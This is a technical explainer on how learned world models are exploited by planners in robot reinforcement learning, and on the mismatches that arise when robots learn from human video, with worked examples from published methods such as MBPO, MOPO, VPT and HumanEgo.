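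$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.0002$, the planner's choice can lose at most 0.08 if both ratios are 1. If hard pushes on a block in contact make up 1 per cent of the data but 52.5 per cent of the chosen policy's visits, then $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 52.5 and the bound on the loss rises to at least 2. A large $c_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable if nobody has recorded anything like the better policy. But $c_{\hat\pi}$ depends on which policy the planner chooses, and the engineer can't know that before collecting the data.

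Ross and Bagnell remove this second ratio by repeating the following steps.

1. The planner finds a good policy for the current model.
2. The engineer takes half of the new transitions from running this policy, and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations.
3. The engineer adds them to all the earlier data and refits the model.

This extends DAgger by replacing the expert with the real table. The robot can observe the result of any push in any position the arm reaches, so nobody has to label the learner's mistakes.

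Running the current policy reveals overestimates, because the planner tries policies whose value the model overestimates. It may not reveal underestimates, because the planner avoids policies whose value the model underestimates. The exploration data help correct underestimates if they cover what a good policy would do.

The method requires a model that can fit all the data well and an arm that can safely carry out bad plans. The version that Ross and Bagnell analyse also takes a lot of time on the real arm. To sample from the discounted visitation distribution, they stop each run with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step and keep only the last transition. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the arm takes an average of 20 steps for each transition kept.

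### Ensembles and short rollouts

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same purpose. *Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual version, in which each network starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the recordings. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where they have to extrapolate.

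In the example with 20 hard-push policies, suppose five networks make independent errors and the planner uses the lowest of their five predictions. The planner then overrates a hard push only if all five networks do, so the chance that it chooses one falls from 99.97 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Training and running five networks takes roughly five times as much computation as one, and their errors are rarely independent. If no recording contains a hard push, all five may wrongly predict that hard pushes work like gentle ones, and their agreement would make that prediction look more reliable than it is.

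Janner and colleagues combined an ensemble with short rollouts in *Model-Based Policy Optimization*, or MBPO. The algorithm picks a state the robot has visited and predicts a few steps from it under the current policy, choosing a network from the ensemble at random for each step. It then trains the policy on a mixture of real and predicted transitions, while the robot keeps collecting new data.

Short rollouts leave less time for errors to compound. With a total variation error of 1 per cent per step, the predicted and real state distributions are guaranteed to share 95 per cent of their probability after five steps, but only 13 per cent after 200. Starting rollouts from real states also keeps the policy from going through a long sequence of imaginary ones.

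However, a policy trained on five-step rollouts can still plan more than five steps ahead, because the critic combines many short predictions to estimate the long-term return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the safe-horizon formula still uses that number. Short rollouts also give the policy less experience of situations far from anything the robot has done.

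Shen and colleagues note that such methods still leave a mismatch between real and simulated data. They add a training step that makes the model's internal representations of the two more alike, and report faster learning than MBPO on simulated control tasks. The added step requires extra training for each network and doesn't supply facts about unrecorded actions.

### Penalties for uncertainty

If the robot can't collect more data, the planner can avoid actions whose results the model can't predict reliably. MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward,

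$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) is stricter. If a transition is too uncertain, the modelled agent enters a state that it can never leave, so the planner learns to avoid the transition altogether.

Suppose the model predicts 18.5 for a hard push that really earns 10.5. To make the planner prefer gentle pushes, the total penalty must exceed 1.6. Now suppose another new policy really earns 18, and the model predicts this correctly but is just as uncertain about it. The planner should choose this policy, but no penalty makes it do so, because it chooses the hard push when the penalty is below 1.6 and gentle pushes when it is above 1.6.

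Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, also criticise pessimism for limiting exploration and generalisation. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, provide some evidence for this. They added an uncertainty penalty to two existing planning agents and tested them on three collections of simulated tasks. The penalty lowered TD-MPC2's performance in all three collections. It slightly improved the performance of BMPC, whose value estimates were more accurate, in two of them.

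If the robot can explore safely, it may do better to seek out uncertain actions than to avoid them. Algorithms such as the one by Kearns and Singh reward the agent for trying these actions, because the results improve the model. Whether the agent should avoid or seek uncertainty therefore depends on whether it can still update its model with what it learns.

Another form of caution is to train on the model's worst outcomes. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) optimises the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories. This is equivalent to letting an opponent make any trajectory up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the opponent can make a rare slip ten times as common. But the opponent can't introduce outcomes that have zero probability under the model, such as fireballs when the modelled monsters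 never shoot.

### Replanning after every action

A planner that replans from the real state after every action doesn't carry old prediction errors into the next plan. If a pushed block slides 5 mm further than predicted, the next plan starts from the block's actual position. But replanning can't correct an error that the model makes every time. If the model always underestimates how often hard pushes slip, the planner may choose a hard push at every step.

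Replanning also has to be fast. TD-MPC2's standard planner evaluates the model 9,216 times before each action. Dream-MPC needs 15 evaluations because it starts from the suggestions of a trained policy and adjusts them by following the gradient of the predicted return. Spieler and Behnke timed both planners with BMPC on one task, where the standard planner took 18.8 milliseconds per action and Dream-MPC took 18.2. The times are probably this close because a graphics processor can evaluate the standard planner's candidates in parallel, while Dream-MPC also has to compute gradients.

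To save time, most such planners predict only a few steps and use a learned value function to estimate the return from later steps. The planner can then exploit errors in the value function too. In BMPC's tests on a simulated running dog, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.59 for Dream-MPC. Disagreement between five value networks correlated even more strongly with low returns, at −0.80. These correlations don't show which caused which, since a dog that falls over both scores badly and enters states that the networks have had less training on.

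Spieler and Behnke also looked for model exploitation directly. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright, they compared predicted and actual returns in ten test episodes for each of three training runs and found only small differences. They suggest that the short prediction horizon and constant replanning may explain this, but caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

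This evidence is encouraging but limited. Dream-MPC's average return on the task was only 147 out of a possible 1,000. The small gap suggests that the planner had not found a plan that looked excellent but failed in practice, but it doesn't show that the model could reliably be used to identify good plans. On other tasks, Spieler and Behnke found that a longer planning horizon or more optimisation sometimes reduced performance, possibly because the model was inaccurate.

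### Policies trained wholly inside a model

Despite the risk of exploitation, many researchers now train policies entirely on experience predicted by learned models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites the Dreamer family of agents, including Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), as a leading example. Researchers usually judge these models by their predictive accuracy or by how well the resulting policy performs. Neither measure shows whether the model would rank other policies correctly.

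The version of Dreamer that Spieler and Behnke tested shows how training inside a model can work. Each imagined rollout starts from a state inferred from real recordings and lasts 15 steps, and a value network estimates the later rewards. Between rounds of training, the agent acts in the real environment and adds the results to its data. The agent scored 751 out of 1,000 on a simulated running task, so its policy had learned something that worked outside the model. Unlike the Doom controller, this agent could find its model's mistakes by acting on them, and the results could then be used to correct the model.

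### Repairing a model from human judgements

If new robot data are too expensive or dangerous, people may still be able to recognise the model's worst mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show an annotator two imagined rollouts and ask which is more physically realistic. Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a rollout $\sigma$, given its starting state and actions. Training treats the model's probability of preferring the first rollout as

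$$\Pr(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1))}}$$

and adjusts the model to agree with the annotator. If the realistic rollout has $\ell = -12$ and the unrealistic one has $\ell = -10$, the formula gives the realistic one only a 12 per cent chance of winning. Training would then raise its probability relative to the other.

Annotators comparing a model's rollouts have to be asked which one is more realistic. If they are asked which one does better at a maze, they might choose one that passes through a wall because it reaches the exit sooner. The model would then learn to produce more of the errors that a planner could exploit.

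A single preference contains much less information than a recorded transition. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they needed around a million preferences to match the accuracy they got from 1,000 transitions. A program that knew the true dynamics provided these preferences, so training with human annotators, who make mistakes, might take even more.

RENEW reduces the number of labels needed by starting with an existing model and beginning more of the rollouts in states where an ensemble disagrees. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 preferences raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the starting states were chosen uniformly. The advantage was smaller in 20-by-20 mazes, at 94.9 per cent against 93.2. These figures measure the model's accuracy, not the return of policies trained in it, so a planner might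 still find and use the remaining errors.

An annotator could easily reject a rollout of the arm in which the block passes through the gripper. But a block that slides 1.25 m looks just as realistic as one that slides 1 m. RENEW targets only obvious violations of physics, so the engineer would still need measurements from the real table to correct the friction.

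## What a video of a human does not tell a robot

A video of a person pushing a block across a table shows real friction and contact, which a simulator only approximates, and it can be made without operating a robot. But the video contains no motor commands, and a human hand differs from a robot's gripper, so training a robot on such videos introduces several mismatches at once.

### Why engineers want human video

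Robot recordings are expensive because each one needs a robot, someone to steer it and someone to set up the scene. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys an alternative, video from cameras that people wear while they cook, tidy or assemble things. One collection of such video, Ego4D, contains 3,700 hours of daily activities.

Human video's advantage may now lie more in variety and cost than in hours. ABC130K, a collection of demonstrations by two-armed robots, has about 3,500 hours but covers only 195 tasks. Wang and colleagues warn that datasets can't be generally compared by size or diversity, because researchers count hours differently and the datasets overlap. These figures also leave out ordinary internet video, which people made for other purposes.

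### What the video lacks and what it changes

*Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) lists most of the problems. Human videos have no recorded actions or rewards, and the action space, body, viewpoint and surroundings differ from the robot's. The table also includes differences in dynamics and the tendency of recordings to show success.

| Problem | Example for the block |
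|---|---|
| Missing actions | The video shows the block moving but no motor commands |
| Missing rewards | Nobody marked the moment when the block counted as on the square |
| Different body | The person has five fingers and the gripper has two jaws |
| Different viewpoint and appearance | The person's camera moves with the head and shows a hand, while the robot's camera is fixed and shows a gripper |
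| Different dynamics | Skin grips the block better than the gripper's pads do |
| Selection of successes | People delete the recordings in which they dropped the block |

Human video does not record actions or rewards, and this would be true even if the demonstrator and the robot were identical. The other four problems are distribution shifts because they change which observations, motions or outcomes the training data contain.

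A different body changes which actions are possible. Even when two robots are the same make, the same action can have different effects because their dynamics differ, for example if one has a weak battery. The *embodiment gap* between a person and a robot usually includes both kinds of difference, along with differences in reach, sensing and force.

Engineers can fill in missing rewards by assumption. Schmeckpeper and colleagues give a large reward to the last frame of each video and a small or zero reward to every other frame. This works if the recording stops when the person succeeds. If the person pushes the block onto the square and then reaches for a pen, the large reward goes to reaching for the pen.

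Selecting which recordings to keep can also distort the apparent dynamics. In the earlier toy problem, a gentle push makes the block slip one time in ten and a hard push one time in two. If people keep only the recordings in which the block never slips, the slip rate in the archive is zero for both pushes, however many recordings it contains. Wang and colleagues list 22 collections of human video, and only two of the descriptions mention errors. Those two collections contain about 100 hours in total.

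In *What Makes Representation Learning from Videos Hard for Control?*, Zhao, Karamcheti and colleagues measured some of these shifts separately in simulation. They trained a network to summarise images from 200 videos with no recorded actions, then used its summaries as input to a policy trained by behaviour cloning on 5 to 100 demonstrations from the target robot. The table compares videos that differed from the target in one respect with videos recorded in the target setting.

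| What differed in the videos | Loss of success, image network frozen | Loss of success, image network trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | Up to 21% | 8–12% |
| Object colours | 11% | 8% |
| Robot arm | No better than training from scratch | 11% |

These losses probably understate the problem with human video, since the other bodies were robot arms, not human hands. Every policy also learned from demonstrations with recorded commands, so the experiment doesn't show how well a robot could act if it were trained only on video.

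Zhao and colleagues also varied how well the robot in the videos performed, and found that successful recordings are not always the best for learning to interpret images. When they trained the image network further, the best policies for lifting a cube came from videos with so much random motion that almost every attempt failed. The random motion probably helped by showing the arm and the cube in more positions.

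### When only the actions are missing

In the simplest form of *imitation from observation*, the robot learns from a recording of its own arm doing the task, with the motor commands deleted. The body, camera and dynamics are the same as in deployment, and only the actions are missing. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) includes demonstrators with different dynamics or bodies, but classifies these cases separately because they need different methods.

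If a video shows a demonstrator identical to the robot, the robot can reproduce every recorded motion. The video doesn't include the commands that produced those motions, but the robot can try many commands of its own and record the results. An *inverse dynamics model* trained on these trials infers which command led from one observation to the next, so it can label the video with the missing commands.

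Schmeckpeper and colleagues tested ways to fill in missing commands and rewards on a simulated arm that pushed a puck. The arm learned from recordings without commands and from its own practice. Inferred commands worked about as well as the true ones. Setting every missing command to zero still sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. Setting every missing reward to zero slowed learning, but the arm still found the best policy. Zero was the correct reward for nearly every frame, so this introduced few errors.

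If the demonstrator's dynamics differ from the robot's, the robot may be unable to reproduce the recording step by step. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a slow robot that tries to imitate a fast one. The robot could instead try to visit each state as often as the demonstrator does. However, an agent that moves clockwise around a circle visits each state as often as one that moves anticlockwise. Comparing pairs of successive states would distinguish the two directions, but the robot must then be able to make the same transitions as the demonstrator.

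### The exact cost of not seeing the actions

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out how imitation with actions differs from imitation without them when both agents have the same dynamics. Their result uses the inverse dynamics of a policy $\pi$, the probability that action $a$ caused the transition from $s$ to $s'$:

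$$I_\pi(a \mid s,s') = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b P(s' \mid s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

The probability that a particular action produced an observed outcome depends on the policy as well as on the physics. Suppose an arm can press down on a rigid block with a force of 5 or 20 newtons, and the block stays still either way. If the demonstrator uses 5 N nine times in ten, the probability that a 5 N press was used, given that the block stayed still, is 0.9. If the imitator uses each force half the time, the same probability for its presses is 0.5.

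Let $D(p\,\|\,q)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Write $d^\pi$ for the imitator's visitation distribution and $d^E$ for the expert's. The theorem is

$$D\left(I_\pi \,\|\, I_E\right) = D\left(d^\pi(s,a)\,\|\,d^E(s,a)\right) - D\left(d^\pi(s,s')\,\|\,d^E(s,s')\right),$$

where the left side is an average over the imitator's transitions. Yang and colleagues call it *inverse dynamics disagreement*. Imitation with actions tries to reduce the first term on the right, and imitation without actions can reduce only the second.

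The proof factors the probability of a state, action and next state in two ways. The first is $d(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$. Both agents have the same dynamics, so $P$ cancels from the ratio of the imitator's probability to the expert's. The second is $d(s,s')\,I(a \mid s,s')$, which splits the logarithm of the same ratio into a part for transitions and a part for actions. Equating the two results gives the theorem. The original version of the imitation method that Yang and colleagues analyse uses a different divergence, for which the equation holds only up to an error that disappears as the imitator's transitions approach the expert's.

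In the pressing example, the transitions are identical, so an imitator without actions has nothing left to improve. The divergence with actions is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51,$$

and all of it is inverse dynamics disagreement. If the imitator always used 20 N, the disagreement would rise to 2.30 and the recordings would still match perfectly.

The disagreement is zero if only one action can cause each transition, because both inverse models then identify that action with certainty, whatever the policies. The paper's proof also assumes deterministic dynamics, but that assumption is unnecessary. The disagreement is also zero if the imitator happens to choose among equivalent actions in the same proportions as the expert. The single-action condition usually fails for a robot hand with many joints, because different combinations of joint forces can produce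 the same change of pose.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect in a grid maze where reaching the target earned 100 points. The agent lost 1 point for each step if it used the original action and 5 if it used an equivalent one. The table shows average scores as they added equivalent actions.

| Equivalent actions per move | Imitation with actions | Imitation without actions | Without actions, with a bonus for variety |
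|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 48.3 | 56.0 |
| 11 | 69 | 28.3 | 49.0 |

When only one action could produce each move, the methods did about equally well, as the theorem predicts. The last column shows Yang and colleagues' proposed remedy, which rewards the imitator for varied states and actions. This can keep the imitator from settling on an action that the expert avoids, but it can't show which action the expert preferred.

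The gap was also large for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where imitation scored 5,509 with actions and −1,415 without them. This is weaker evidence for the theorem because different motor torques in Ant may usually produce different next states. If so, much of the loss comes from the difficulty of learning from small differences rather than from true ambiguity.

### A grasp that the gripper cannot make

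Now suppose a person picks up the block with five fingers and turns it around inside the hand. A simple two-jaw gripper cannot do this, whatever command it is given. The theorem no longer applies, because its proof requires the hand and the gripper to have the same dynamics.

Schmeckpeper and colleagues handle this difference by assuming that the human's problem and the robot's are *isomorphic*, meaning that some reversible translation turns every human state and action into a robot state and action with the same results and rewards. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. The turning movement has no equivalent robot action, but an inverse dynamics model trained on the robot would still output a command for those frames.

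More practice could correct an inaccurate label for a movement the robot can make. When the robot can't make the movement, it needs another plan, such as putting the block down, turning the gripper and grasping the block again. The video doesn't show that plan, but it does show how the block should end up.

### Why more video does not reveal a hidden force

A video may not show how hard a person grips an object, even when the robot's gripper can copy the grasp. Suppose a person slowly lifts a rigid 0.5 kg block by pressing a finger and thumb against opposite sides. They press with 5 N in one recording and 20 N in another, and the images look the same.

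If the two forces produce the same images with the same probability, each video $v_i$ is equally likely under either. For $n$ independent videos,

$$\frac{\Pr(v_1,\dots,v_n \mid 5\text{ N})}{\Pr(v_1,\dots,v_n \mid 20\text{ N})} = 1 \times 1 \times \cdots \times 1 = 1.$$

Collecting more videos or training a larger network doesn't reduce the engineer's uncertainty about the force, because the images contain no evidence about it.

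The force matters because friction at the two contacts can support a weight of at most $2\mu F$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $F$ is the pressing force. If skin has a coefficient of 0.8, a 5 N press supports up to 8 N, which is enough to hold the 4.9 N block. If the gripper's pads have a coefficient of 0.4, the same press supports 4 N and the block slips. The robot must press with at least 6.1 N, so even if a glove measured the person's force, the robot would drop the block by copying it.

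The argument applies only to forces that have no visible effect. A sponge compresses more under 20 N than under 5 N, so a video of it contains evidence about force. Wang and colleagues claim more cautiously that vision alone cannot *fully* determine forces and contact. They also note that a robot can lose its grip even when a motion adapted from video respects all its joint limits.

Human video also may not cover every state the robot reaches, such as holding a block tilted between its jaws or having its elbow at a mechanical stop that no human arm has. If people never reach such a state, it has zero probability in human video, however much they record. A network may generalise to these states from similar ones, but the videos can't confirm that it has done so correctly.

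### What video can still teach

Supporters of human video can accept all this and reply that the robot doesn't need the person's forces. A video can show the goal, the order of the steps and how the objects move, and the robot can learn by practicing how to produce that motion. Schmeckpeper and colleagues point out that a door turns on its hinges whether a person or a robot pulls the handle. A video of the block task shows that the block should end on the square, and that the person first moves a cup out of the way.

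Two findings support this reply. Zhao and colleagues found that giving the image network the recorded actions during its first training made little difference to how well the resulting policies performed. In Schmeckpeper and colleagues' experiments, human videos roughly halved the practice a simulated robot needed to learn to push an object and open a drawer. In both cases, though, the robot's own data supplied the link between commands and results.

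Goals and steps also depend partly on the body. A person may hold a jar with one hand and unscrew the lid with the other, but a one-armed robot has to clamp the jar first. Progress can also be hard to infer from the images. Wang and colleagues note that time passes without progress during a pause, and that recovering from a mistake may require undoing earlier steps. An algorithm that assumes later frames are always closer to the goal would misjudge both cases.

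### Copying the wrong cause

Even if an engineer knew every action in a recording, the reasons for those actions would be missing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking well from the light. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes. If the dashboard is left out of the images, the network has to use the pedestrian instead and drives better.

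*Causal confusion* occurs when an imitator relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the original set-up as one where the learner observes everything that influences the expert but doesn't know which of its observations do so. Human video can make this worse, because a person may react to something that no camera records, such as the feel of a block starting to slip. A policy that uses only the images must then rely on things that accompany the true cause.

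The problem is closely tied to distribution shift. In the demonstrations, the light comes on when the human driver brakes. Once the imitator drives, its own actions control the light, so it no longer shows when a human driver would brake. As with compounding error, testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the mistake. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes confused agents as having low error on recordings but performing poorly in use.

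A common version is the *copycat problem*, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies. The imitator infers the previous action from past frames and repeats it. Suppose a person alternates between pushing the block and pausing, switching every 20 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the person 95 per cent of the time, but once it starts pushing, it never stops.

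De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to what the imitator saw in several simulated tasks and games. The imitators then needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did as well. In Pong, the extra information lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the game score.

One driving experiment compared a policy that saw the car's past path with one that didn't. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better. But when driving, it needed an average of 2.94 interventions, against 1.30 for the policy without the history. This pattern fits causal confusion, although these figures don't show which inputs the policy relied on.

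### Why nobody can ask the demonstrator

DAgger would expose the braking mistake, because the expert would see a pedestrian in front of the car and label the state "brake" even though the light was off. De Haan and colleagues propose a method that requires fewer questions to the expert. They train one network to act on any subset of the input features, which gives $2^n$ candidate policies for $n$ features, or 1,024 for ten. They then ask the expert about the states where these policies disagree most.

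An engineer working from archived recordings usually can't reach the person in the video, and reaching them might not help much. The person could say what they would do with their hand, but the robot needs a command for its gripper, perhaps in a position that no hand has ever been in. An operator steering the robot remotely could give that command, but each correction would then be a new robot demonstration, the expensive kind of data that the videos were supposed to replace.

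The alternatives to asking also need something that an archive may lack. De Haan and colleagues can run the candidate policies and compare their returns, but this requires a reward and a robot that can fail safely. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid asking by controlling the state in which each attempt starts, which nobody can do for an old recording. The robot could also learn a reward from other people who watch its attempts and say which they prefer. *Causal Machine Learning* reports an experiment on three robot tasks in which rewards learned this way also suffered from causal confusion, even with many comparisons.

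Two remedies can work on recordings alone. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* assumes in advance that the misleading clue is the previous action, so its method doesn't need to run the policy during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator was looking to guide the imitator towards the relevant parts of the image. Some collections of human video include this data, but most internet video does not. Gaze data also can't identify what the person was responding to if they felt it but didn't see it.

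## Turning human video into robot behaviour

A video of someone playing a computer game lacks the player's actions, but a program can press the same keys as the player and control the same character under the same dynamics. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used this in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* to train a program on online videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools. Their experiment shows how much of the problem comes from the missing actions alone.

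### One keyboard for the person and the program

The method has five steps.

1. Paid players play the game while software records their keypresses and mouse movements.
2. The researchers train an inverse dynamics model on these recordings. It infers each action from the frames before and after it.
3. They collect about 270,000 hours of video from the web and keep about 70,000 hours that show the right version of the game without overlays such as the player's face.
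4. The inverse dynamics model labels every frame of this video with an action.
5. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the labelled video, using only past frames as input.

Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the model has access to what happened next. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well. The best version, trained on 1,962 hours of recordings, predicted 90.6 per cent of keypresses correctly on held-out play and explained 97 per cent of the variance in mouse movement. Even 100 hours gave a fairly accurate model.

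The labelling errors don't compound, because each label depends on real frames rather than earlier labels, but the policy's own errors can still compound once it plays.

Collecting a log from a tree takes 60 attack commands in a row. A policy that attacks at random half the time would succeed about once in $2^{60}$ tries, or roughly a billion billion. The cloned policy learned from the videos to collect logs, and it sometimes turned the wood into a crafting table, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further training by reinforcement learning produced an agent that could make diamond tools, which takes skilled players more than 20 minutes.

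One shift remained even with the same keyboard controls, because the people in the web videos may play differently from the paid players. Later in training, the policy's error on the paid players' recordings began to rise, although its results in the game did not get worse.

The paid players also reached most of the situations shown in the videos. In an earlier method, the learner itself collected the data for the inverse dynamics model, so the model could be unreliable for parts of the video that the learner couldn't yet reproduce. A robot that labels human video with a model trained on its own practice has the same problem.

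### When the body differs as well

Reinforcement Learning with Videos, a method by Schmeckpeper and colleagues, also infers missing commands with an inverse dynamics model. But the model trains only on images of a robot and then has to infer commands from images of a human hand.

To make the two kinds of picture comparable, an encoder turns each image into a list of features $h$. A second network, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that the features came from the robot. The discriminator tries to maximise

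$$\log D(h_{\text{robot}}) + \log\left(1 - D(h_{\text{human}})\right),$$

while the encoder tries to make this quantity small. The inverse dynamics model must also be able to recover the robot's commands from the features, so the encoder can't simply discard everything. If training succeeds, the features no longer reveal whose arm is in the picture. The model can then label the human video, and the robot learns from the labelled video together with its own practice.

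Even if human and robot frames produce similar features overall, a given feature may not mean the same thing in both. Suppose the block is on the square in half of the human frames but in only a tenth of the frames from the robot's early practice. A feature that records whether the block is on the square would then help the discriminator tell the two apart, so training pushes the encoder to drop it. Schmeckpeper and colleagues got the best results when only the inverse dynamics model used the shared features and the policy took the original images as input.

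They used real human videos but a simulated robot, because the pandemic prevented tests on hardware. The simulated robot learned within 750 attempts, which they consider practical for a real robot. The results are evidence that the method can cope with different images, but not that the inferred commands would produce the right contact forces on a physical robot.

### What to extract from the video

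In their survey, Wang and colleagues divide the methods for learning from human video into four groups by what they extract.

| What the method extracts | Mismatch it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the robot's format | Missing actions, different appearance, part of the difference in body | Unseen forces, motions the robot can't make, reconstruction errors |
| Explicit actions and task cues | Missing actions or rewards, sometimes viewpoint | Unseen forces, the translation into robot commands |
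| Visual representations | Unfamiliar objects and scenes | Missing actions, different body and dynamics |
| Latent actions or predictive models | Missing actions, once robot data give the codes a meaning | Camera motion mistaken for action, different body and dynamics |

Many systems combine several of these.

### Drawing a robot over the person

Phantom, one of the methods in the survey, converts a human video into what looks like a robot demonstration. In the block example, a program estimates the position of the person's hand in each frame and works out a matching position for the gripper. The program then erases the person's arm, fills in the background, and draws a robot arm in the matching position. Behaviour cloning can use the resulting pairs of pictures and actions as if someone had steered the robot.

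*Retargeting* means working out the robot's motion from the person's. The simplest version makes the gripper follow the hand as closely as the robot's joints allow. This fails if the person picks up a block 10 cm wide and the gripper opens only 8 cm. Other versions try to keep the same points of contact on the object, or to reproduce the object's motion using whatever robot motion works. Some also test the motion in a physics simulator before using it.

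Errors in the estimated hand position can be hard to notice because the picture and its label contain the same error. If every estimate is 1 cm too far left, the program draws the gripper 1 cm to the left of the block and labels the picture with that position, so the policy learns to close the gripper in the wrong place. Filling in the background can also alter the object or hide the point of contact. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report what share of the videos produced usable demonstrations, since a method that discards most of its video needs more footage than the number of demonstrations suggests.

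Phantom worked without any robot demonstrations in the settings its developers tested. Other systems in this group need extra information about the scene, such as the separate scan of the workspace that WARPED requires. Even a perfect conversion of human video supplies only positions, not forces.

### Recording how the hand moves

Engineers can avoid some of this guesswork by recording the hand's motion along with the video. For the *EgoDex* (2025) dataset, a worn device tracked the wearer's head, arms and finger joints in three dimensions while it filmed. The recordings contain no robot commands, but the hand's path can substitute for them if a gripper can follow it.

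In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained robots this way without any robot demonstrations. A person wore camera glasses that track the head and hands, and performed each task for 30 minutes. The software treats the thumb and index finger as the two jaws of a gripper. The midpoint between the fingertips gives the gripper's position, and the distance between them shows whether it is open or closed. The software then removes the arm from the picture and draws a simple gripper in its place.

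Its main idea is to describe the scene by where the hands are *relative to each object*. Each object or hand gets a list of 29 numbers, which includes its own position and orientation and those of both hands as seen from it. If the matrices $T_E$ and $T_H$ describe the poses of an object and a hand as the camera measures them, the list contains $T_E^{-1}T_H$. Moving the camera multiplies both matrices by the same matrix $G$, which cancels:

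$$(G\,T_E)^{-1}(G\,T_H) = T_E^{-1}G^{-1}G\,T_H = T_E^{-1}T_H.$$

This part of the description is the same from any viewpoint, as long as the software locates the objects correctly. But the object's own position depends on the camera, so the policy learns to handle that variation from demonstrations with many head positions.

On the robot, the policy receives the same kind of description, computed from a fixed camera and the arm's joint angles. With 30 minutes of human video per task, it succeeded in 92.5 per cent of attempts across four tasks: serving bread, restacking cups, watering flowers with two arms and turning a crank. Each task was attempted 40 times. With 15 minutes per task, the success rate was 75 per cent. Five other methods that learn from human video averaged between 1.9 and 45 per cent with the same 30 minutes, though the HumanEgo team had reimplemented them.

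The most informative comparison is with robot data. ACT, an established imitation method, averaged 51.2 per cent after training on 30 minutes of remote-controlled robot demonstrations per task. The gap of 41 percentage points reflects differences in both the data and the policy, but on the bread task the researchers also trained their own policy on robot data.

| Training data for the bread task | Policy | Success |
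|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of human video | HumanEgo | 95% |
| 8 minutes of human video | HumanEgo | 57.5% |
| 30 minutes of robot demonstrations | HumanEgo | 65% |
| 30 minutes of robot demonstrations | ACT | 52.5% |

The policy trained on robot demonstrations did 30 points worse than the one trained on human demonstrations, even though the robot demonstrations involved no change of body. A human demonstration took about 40 seconds and a robot demonstration about 60, so half an hour gave roughly 45 human demonstrations or 30 robot ones. The number of demonstrations probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a policy trained on about 12 human demonstrations (8 minutes) came within 8 points of one trained on 30 robot demonstrations. The human demonstrations were also smoother and covered more object positions. For this task, better coverage apparently mattered more than matching the body,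 but this is only one task, and a fairly easy one for a two-jaw gripper.

To test other shifts, Wang, He and colleagues changed one condition at a time on the bread and cup tasks. Average success stayed between 85 and 91.25 per cent with a new background, lighting, viewpoint or set of objects, compared with 91.25 per cent in the original conditions. The same trained policy controlled two other makes of arm, a Franka and a UR10, once they had measured where the camera was relative to each arm. All the arms had two-jaw grippers, so this tested a change of arm much more than a change of hand.

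Removing parts of the system on the watering task showed which mismatch mattered most.

| Input to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original human images | 7.5% |
| Images with the arm removed and a gripper drawn in | 20% |
| Robot images, with no visual mismatch | 32.5% |
| Object and hand positions only | 75% |
| Original human images plus positions | 85% |
| Edited images plus positions | 95% |

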